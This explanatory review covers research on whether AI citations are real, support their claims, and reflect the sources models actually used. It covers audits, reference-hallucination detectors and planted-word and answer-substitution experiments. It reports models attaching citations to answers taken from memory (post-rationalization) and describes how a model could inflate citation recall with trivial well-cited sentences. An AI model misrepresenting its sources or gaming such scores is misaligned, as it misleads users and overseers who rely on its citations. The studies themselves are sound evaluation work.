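A citation can fail because the source doesn't exist, doesn't support the sentence, or supports only part of it. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found examples of the last two when they asked three AI tools about 300 documents on a possible US ban of TikTok. ChatGPT presented the ban as a response to Chinese policy, which the cited document never mentions. More often, the tools dropped an attribution, for example by stating as fact an opinion that a senator gave at a hearing. The document showed only that the senator had expressed that opinion.

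One annotator found errors in 12 of the 40 responses. Errors appeared in 2 of the 15 responses from NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers, and in 10 of the 25 from ChatGPT and Gemini. Citations may not explain NotebookLM's lower error rate, because a difference of this size could be chance and the tools also differ in how they search and read documents.

Larger audits have covered deep research agents, which run many web searches and write a long report with citations:

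- *DeepTRACE* (2025) used a model judge to audit search engines and research agents, including products from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google. Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80%.
- *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark called DRBench, on which the cited page supported the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search.
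- The same paper cites DRACO, a set of 100 tasks taken from real use of Perplexity. The best system reached 65% for citation quality.

These audits used different questions and scoring rules, so the percentages can't be used to rank the products. Most of the systems date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

Even experts can be wrong about claims in long reports, which are hard to check. In *DeepFact* (2026), experts who checked such claims unaided were right only 60.8% of the time on claims with known answers. They did better when they could review an AI agent's verdict and reasons. Careful checking is also slow. For *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two annotators checked about 8,800 actions and claims from 20 research runs. They agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.83), but each pass took 25 to 50 hours.

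The share of claims that have any citation is easier to measure, but it is a poor guide to whether the evidence supports them. *CryptoAnalystBench* (Eswaran, Golev and colleagues, 2026) measured both citation and support for agents that answer questions about cryptocurrency. GPT-OSS 120B cited a source for slightly more of its claims than Qwen 235B did (89.9% compared with 87.0%), but more of its claims had no support in anything it had retrieved (5.5% compared with 1.8%). The paper also mentions SourceCheckup, an earlier audit of medical answers, which found incomplete support in 50% to 90% of cases.

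### Checking that a source exists

A program looks for invented sources by searching publication databases for the title in each reference. This is also string matching, and it has the same two kinds of error.

*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used the letter-by-letter fuzzy matching described earlier to flag any reference whose title was less than 90% similar to the closest title found. At that threshold, a long title can differ by a whole word and still pass. For example, the invented title "Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Code with Citations" passes because it differs from the title of the ALCE paper by only four letters, making the two about 94% similar.

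They ran the program on 2.2 million references from 56,381 computer science papers published between 2020 and 2025. After they had removed text-extraction errors, 2,530 flagged references remained. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking them by hand:

| Result of the manual check | References | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real publication | 1,301 | 51.4% |
| Website, code repository or other non-academic source | 490 | 19.4% |
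| Invalid | 739 | 29.2% |

Of the 739 invalid references, 603 were untraceable. One of these, in a 2025 conference paper, credits "Alex Brown and James Wilson" with an article on watermarking source code, but nobody could find the article. The other 136 had wrong details. For example, one paper shortened a real article's title so much that the search missed it.

So fewer than a third of the flags were right. But when Xu and colleagues ran the same program on references that 13 language models had produced on request, 392 of a sample of 400 flags were right. The difference is mostly because bad references made up about half of the models' output but only about 0.03% of the published references.

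The researchers also checked 400 references that had passed and found no invalid ones. This suggests that a typical passing reference is valid, but the sample is too small to rule out an error rate of up to about 0.75%. At that rate, they would have missed about 16,000 invalid references among 2.2 million, far more than the 739 they found.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated how many references were invented without deciding which individual ones were fake. They looked up 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, and their first search failed to match 4.9% of them. Removing non-academic sources cut this to 2.33%, extracting the titles again cut it to 1.54%, and a further search on Google Scholar reduced it more. They then counted only the excess over the rate from before language models were in wide use, assuming that ordinary matching errors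 had stayed the same. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, a preprint site, and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a collection of journal articles. Across four collections, they estimate 146,932 invented references for 2025. Treating every failure of the first search as an invention would have overestimated the problem many times over.

A check that matches authors and year as well as title can still make mistakes. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, gave title similarity 60 points, authors 20 and year 20, and confirmed a reference at 80 points. A real title with the right year therefore passes even if every author is wrong. Another model with web search checked a sample of 75 confirmed references and 75 that the program had called hallucinated. It found that all the confirmed references were real, but so were 8 of those called hallucinated.

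The databases are becoming less reliable. When several papers copy the same invented reference, Google Scholar can list it as an entry, and a later title search will find it. Zhao and colleagues accepted a title if several papers had cited it consistently, so their method could miss invented references that had been copied this way.

For now, asking a language model instead may be worse. Xu and colleagues gave 13 models, all released by September 2025, 100 references each, half of them valid. With web search on, the models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

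Even a perfect title search would not catch real sources that don't support the claim. Zhao and colleagues consider these more common and harder to detect than invented ones.

### How a high citation score can mislead

Citation recall gives every sentence equal weight, so a model can raise its score by adding trivial sentences with good citations. Suppose an answer makes four important claims and its citations support two, so its recall is 50%. If the model adds six sentences such as "The Canadian Pacific Railway is in Canada", each with a good citation, recall rises to 8/10, or 80%, even though the citations still support only two of the four important claims.

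Copying scores even higher on citation checks. Gao and colleagues tested a system that returned the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. Its citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but its answers contained only 18.9% of the short answers the questions called for. ChatGPT's answers contained 40.4%, with a citation recall of 73.6%. This is why ALCE reports correctness separately.

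ALCE and TREC both give uncited sentences a score of zero, which makes sense for factual claims but not for "I'm happy to help". In long reports, one citation may also cover a whole paragraph. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) therefore instructs annotators to look for a sentence's citations in earlier sentences and in the list of sources at the end. A program that looks only inside the sentence would mark a claim cited elsewhere as unsupported. Searching the whole list of sources would avoid this, but the program would then accept almost any match, much as the inclusion test does.

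Like the verbatim check, a citation check can't catch an error in the source. Eswaran and colleagues describe an answer that gave a cryptocurrency's record price as $0.195, although another tool the agent had used reported $0.1812. Either figure would pass a check against its own source, but they can't both be right. Depending on the model, 5.6% to 9.6% of responses failed to resolve or mention a conflict like this. A citation check also doesn't show whether the model took the figure from the source it cites or added the citation afterwards.

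## Does a match show that the model used the evidence?

A match doesn't show that the model used the evidence, because the model may know the answer from training, as in the earlier Berlin example. This could explain why the models Joren and colleagues tested sometimes answered correctly when the context was insufficient.

Researchers test whether a model used the evidence by changing it, running the model again and comparing the two outputs. In one experiment from November 2026, six small models took between 1% and 16% of the testable claims from memory. Most of the models cited passages for the claims from memory about as often as for the rest.

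### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The model received the cited document as part of its input.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Many other researchers use "faithful" to mean only that the evidence supports the answer, as in the RAGAS faithfulness score. An answer can get full marks on that score, and on citation recall and precision, without meeting the third condition.

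Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for attaching a citation to an answer that didn't come from the cited source. Some systems do this by design, because the model writes its answer before a separate search finds documents to cite. When a model writes its answer and citations together, the citations may or may not be faithful.

Their definition suggests two tests. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it in some other way. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too.

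### Planting words from the answer

Wallat and colleagues designed an experiment based on the second test. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated it with another model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and give this example:

1. The model received five passages and the question of who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger that mentions the role.
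2. A program copied four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4. This passage summarises the plot of a Batman cartoon and doesn't otherwise mention Ledger or the film.
3. The model answered the question again, with everything else unchanged.

It still named Heath Ledger, but now it cited passage 4.

The planted words would also make an inclusion test wrongly accept the new citation. A search for "Heath Ledger" in passage 4 returns 0 before the words are planted and 1 afterwards, although the added fragment doesn't say which part he plays.

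Wallat and colleagues ran the original experiment on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that its developer trained for retrieval-augmented generation. They used Natural Questions and planted short phrases in three kinds of passage:

| Where they planted the phrase | How often the model cited that passage |
|---|---|
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| A passage it had already cited for something else | 55% |
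| A random passage | 12% |

These percentages cover only the reruns in which the model repeated its original statement, 63% to 70% of the total. The headline figure of "up to 57%" comes from one model and passages that already seemed relevant to the question. It measures how easily planted words lead the model to cite a passage, not how many of its ordinary citations are unfaithful.

### A control without planted words

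A model might cite the altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore ran a control without them and subtracted the result:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them

For a retrieved passage that the model didn't cite, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original input, and the model always picks the most likely next token, so it repeats its original answer. For a random passage, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the control rate, which was 0.2% (17 of 7,625 cases).

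The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Khan and Bhuyan had chosen these passages because the model cited them, so the citation rate without the planted words was 100%. With the words planted, the model cited the passages somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, a drop of 10 to 21 percentage points. Without the control, those rates would look like very frequent post-rationalization. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations attached to the sentence that supplied the planted words, planting raised the rate by 11 to 20 points.

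Wallat and colleagues' 55% comes from the same kind of passage and may be too high for the same reason, depending on how strictly they matched citations to statements. Keeping only the reruns that repeated the original statement doesn't solve the problem. In Khan and Bhuyan's control, the four chosen words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers with nothing planted.

Khan and Bhuyan's main results are for retrieved passages that the model hadn't cited. The first column shows Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The other columns show search agents that developers trained from it by reinforcement learning, mainly with rewards for correct final answers.

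| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents was detectably better than the original model. The experiment was large enough to usually detect a change of about seven points, so it doesn't rule out a small improvement. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was three points worse.

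This isn't surprising, because the agents' rewards didn't depend on their citations. But Khan and Bhuyan gave every model the same five passages and didn't let the agents search, so the agents might cite differently in normal use. The rates also depend heavily on the dataset. RAGTruth has longer answers and uses web pages instead of Wikipedia articles, and Khan and Bhuyan couldn't tell which of these differences explains its low rates.

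### Why planted words attract citations

A moved citation shows that a few shared words can be enough to make the model cite a passage, but it doesn't show that the model answered from memory. In the Heath Ledger example, the model may have read the answer in passage 1 and then cited the wrong passage.

Khan and Bhuyan also point out that the model may have been following its instructions, if clumsily, when it cited passage 4. They had told it to answer using only the passages, and after they planted the words, passage 4 did contain part of the answer. They didn't check by hand how often this explanation fits. They also always planted the words at the end of a passage, so the position may have had an effect.

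van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for an explanation inside a model, Llama 3.1 8B. They ran it on questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?", once with a document that gives the answer and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from one run to the other to see which parts changed its tendency to cite.

The state at "Uganda" in the question had a strong effect. The question was the same in both runs, but only the relevant document also contained "Uganda". The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the most influential. Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model decides whether to cite partly by matching names, a process that can run alongside answering without depending on it. That would explain why a planted name attracts a citation. Their evidence comes from one model and mostly from very short documents, so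 other models may work differently.

### Four ways to test the answer

Planting tests where the citation came from. Other experiments test whether the answer itself depended on the passages. Applied to the Heath Ledger question, they would work like this:

| Change | Sign that the model used the passages | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Remove all the passages | The model can no longer answer. | A model that knows the answer may still have read it in a passage. |
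| Supply random passages | The model can no longer answer. | The model may decline to answer although it knows. |
| Replace "Heath Ledger" with "John Wayne" in every passage | The model answers "John Wayne". | The model may read the new name and reject it as implausible. |
| Remove some of the sentences | "Heath Ledger" becomes a less likely answer. | Another sentence may contain the same fact. |

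### Removing or replacing all the evidence

In 2021, models often needed their passages to answer correctly. *Challenges in Generalization in Open Domain Question Answering* (Liu, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) tested Fusion-in-Decoder on Natural Questions. The model answered 53.1% of the questions correctly with retrieved passages but only 3.6% with random ones. When one passage contained the gold answer and the rest were random, it answered 55.5% correctly.

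Nearly all of its correct answers therefore depended on the passages. It had been trained to look for answers in the text it received, so it may have memorized more than this result suggests. Liu and colleagues contrast their result with Krishna and colleagues' finding that models writing long answers gave the same answer whatever passages they received.

Current models remember far more than earlier ones. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested search agents on BrowseComp, a set of difficult questions meant to require a long web search. Without search tools, one model answered 44.5% of them correctly in at least one of four attempts.

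The researchers then let the agents search a fixed collection of documents from which they had removed everything that supported the right answers:

| Model | No search | Search with the supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| Average of all six models tested | 26.1% | 6.2% |

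Agents that ignored the documents would have scored about the same both times. *LiveBrowseComp* concludes that they often guess an answer from memory, then search for confirmation and lose direction if they find none. More than half of their search queries started from their own ideas rather than something they had found. The remaining documents, some of them deliberately misleading, may also have led them to wrong answers.

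This result makes experiments that remove evidence harder to interpret. Suppose an agent recalls the right answer but drops it when no document confirms it. The answer depends on the evidence, so this counts as using the evidence, but only to confirm an answer the agent already had.

A simpler approach is to ask about things the model can't have learned. *LiveBrowseComp* uses 335 human-written questions that each depend on an obscure fact from the previous 90 days. Every model tested scored below 2% on these without search. With search, the scores ranged from 28.0% for MiniMax M2.5 to 43.2% for GPT-5.4, compared with 51% to 77% on BrowseComp. People did about equally well on both sets, solving 31% of the new questions and 30% of the BrowseComp questions.

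When an agent answers one of these questions correctly, it almost certainly found the answer in its search results. But the questions stop working as a test once new models have trained on the facts, and they don't show how an agent treats evidence about things it already knows.

### Changing the answer in the passages

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer in a passage with another of the same type. For example, one question asks whom the United States fought in the First World War. They changed the passage to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan, but the model still answered "Germany".

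They used only questions that the model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated

memorization ratio = pₒ / (pₒ + pₛ)

Here pₒ is the share of questions for which the model keeps its original answer, and pₛ is the share for which it gives the substitute. If a model keeps the original 20% of the time and gives the substitute 50% of the time, the ratio is 0.20 / 0.70, or 29%. The ratio excludes the other 30% of questions, for which the model gives neither answer. A model trained on Natural Questions kept its original answer up to 20% of the time, while one trained on news articles did so up to 75% of the time.

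Other answers were common, and the edits may partly explain this. People who read a sample of the altered passages picked the intended answer 82% of the time, compared with 91% for the originals.

If several passages contain the answer, the experimenter has to change all of them. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports that a model favored the original answer when only some of the passages had changed. Even after the researchers altered every passage, memorization was still 2% to 15%.

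Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, applied this method to models that also cite their sources. They changed a number, often a year, in all five retrieved passages and asked the question again. In one case, the altered passages dated the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952. Qwen2.5-7B still gave the correct year, 1977, and cited three of the passages for it.

| Model | Claims from memory | Share of these claims with a citation |
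|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% |

The four largest models cited passages for 93% to 98% of the claims they took from the passages, so a citation is almost useless for telling whether a claim came from memory. Within the Qwen family, larger models generally relied on memory more often. The largest had only 14 billion parameters, so the trend may not continue in the much bigger models that most people use.

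These rates are lower than those Wallat and colleagues found, partly because the experiments measure different things. A planted phrase can change what the model cites even if the model took its answer from a passage, whereas Abbas and colleagues counted only answers that didn't follow the passages.

Abbas and colleagues' percentages also depend on how they edited the passages. At first they forgot to change the passage titles, so a model could read the original year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test would wrongly record that the answer came from memory. After they edited the titles and dropped questions that contained the value, the rate for Qwen2.5-7B fell from 18.7% to 8.2%.

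The share of answers counted as memory also depends on how far the year is moved. For Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% for changes of 2 to 5 years, 8.2% for 18 to 40 years and 16.3% for 120 to 200 years. If a model gives a different date because the one in the passage is absurd, it has used the passage sensibly, but the test still counts its answer as memory. The 4.6% is therefore probably the best of the three estimates.

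In about a quarter of its responses, Qwen2.5-14B gave both the altered value and the one it remembered, and warned that the source might be wrong. Abbas and colleagues counted these claims as coming from the passages. Excluding them raises the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

They also found that a model's ability to answer from memory is a poor guide to whether it did so. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the altered passages for 191 of these. A developer who concluded that the model had ignored the passages because it could answer without them would usually be wrong.

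Larger edits cause other problems. *MemoReason* (2026) points out that rewriting whole passages can change their sentence structure, where the evidence appears, and the reasoning a question requires. A model might then do worse because the task is harder, not because its memory no longer helps.

### Can a support check detect memory?

With ordinary passages, a support check can't distinguish an answer the model remembered from one it read, because the passage may support both. Abbas and colleagues tested entailment models on cited passages that had been altered so they no longer contained the remembered value. This should have made claims from memory much easier to identify, but the entailment models did no better than chance.

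Abbas and colleagues argue that this failure is inherent in checking support. That is true of ordinary passages, but here the passages contradicted the remembered claims. The result looks more like the weakness described earlier, in which entailment models miss a wrong detail when most of the words match.

String matching would have done much better in this case. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passages contained the model's value for none of the 35 claims from memory and 96.5% of the claims from the passages. The separation is near-perfect partly because the researchers also used string matching to decide which claims came from memory. Still, a match helps show whether the model used the passages once someone has changed the answer in them.

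### Removing part of the context

Someone may want to know which sentence a model used, not just whether it used the passages at all. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, developed a method for this:

1. Split the context into sentences.
2. Make many versions of it, each with a random selection of the sentences left out.
3. For each version, calculate the probability p that the model would write its original answer.
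4. Fit a simple model that predicts log(p / (1 − p)) by adding up a weight for each sentence present. The fitting method sets most weights to zero.

A sentence with a large positive weight made the answer more likely. In one example, 32 versions of a 98-sentence context were enough. ContextCite can also find a sentence that the model misread, which a search for supporting evidence would miss.

Repeated information is a problem for this method. Each sentence has a 50% chance of being left out, so if n sentences contain the same fact, all of them are missing from only 1 in 2ⁿ versions. With 32 versions, we would expect this eight times for two sentences, once for five and almost never for ten. If any of them remains, the model can still give its answer, so none of the sentences may seem to matter much. The same can happen if the model has memorized the fact, because it can then answer even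 when all of the sentences are missing.

Abbas and colleagues tried ContextCite on Qwen2.5-7B. Given one claim from memory and one from the passages, it would identify the one from memory 50.7% of the time, about as often as guessing would. They suggest this is because removing a passage leaves the model free to use the others or its memory, while changing the answer forces it to choose. ContextCite also needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide, whereas planting words or changing an answer only requires a second run.

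### Asking the model

A developer could also ask the model where its answer came from. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what the reply to that question depends on. They gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a question such as "What is the capital of France?" After answering, each model reported its source as "context" or "knowledge".

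After the model answered but before it was asked about its source, the researchers edited its cache, which stores the results of processing the earlier text. Replacing the part for the document with an unrelated fact never changed the model's reply about its source. They then replaced the part for the question and answer with one from another run, where the model had given the same answer but reported a different source, and the reply changed every time. The models therefore based their reports on information stored while they were answering, not on rereading the document.

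The models' reports of where their answers came from may still be inaccurate. When the document named Paris as the capital, the models reported "context", even though they gave the same answer when the document was about something else. The stored information may record only that the document contained the answer, not that the model relied on it. Afendulev and colleagues also kept only the runs in which the model first reported the source they expected, so their results don't show how often such reports are right.
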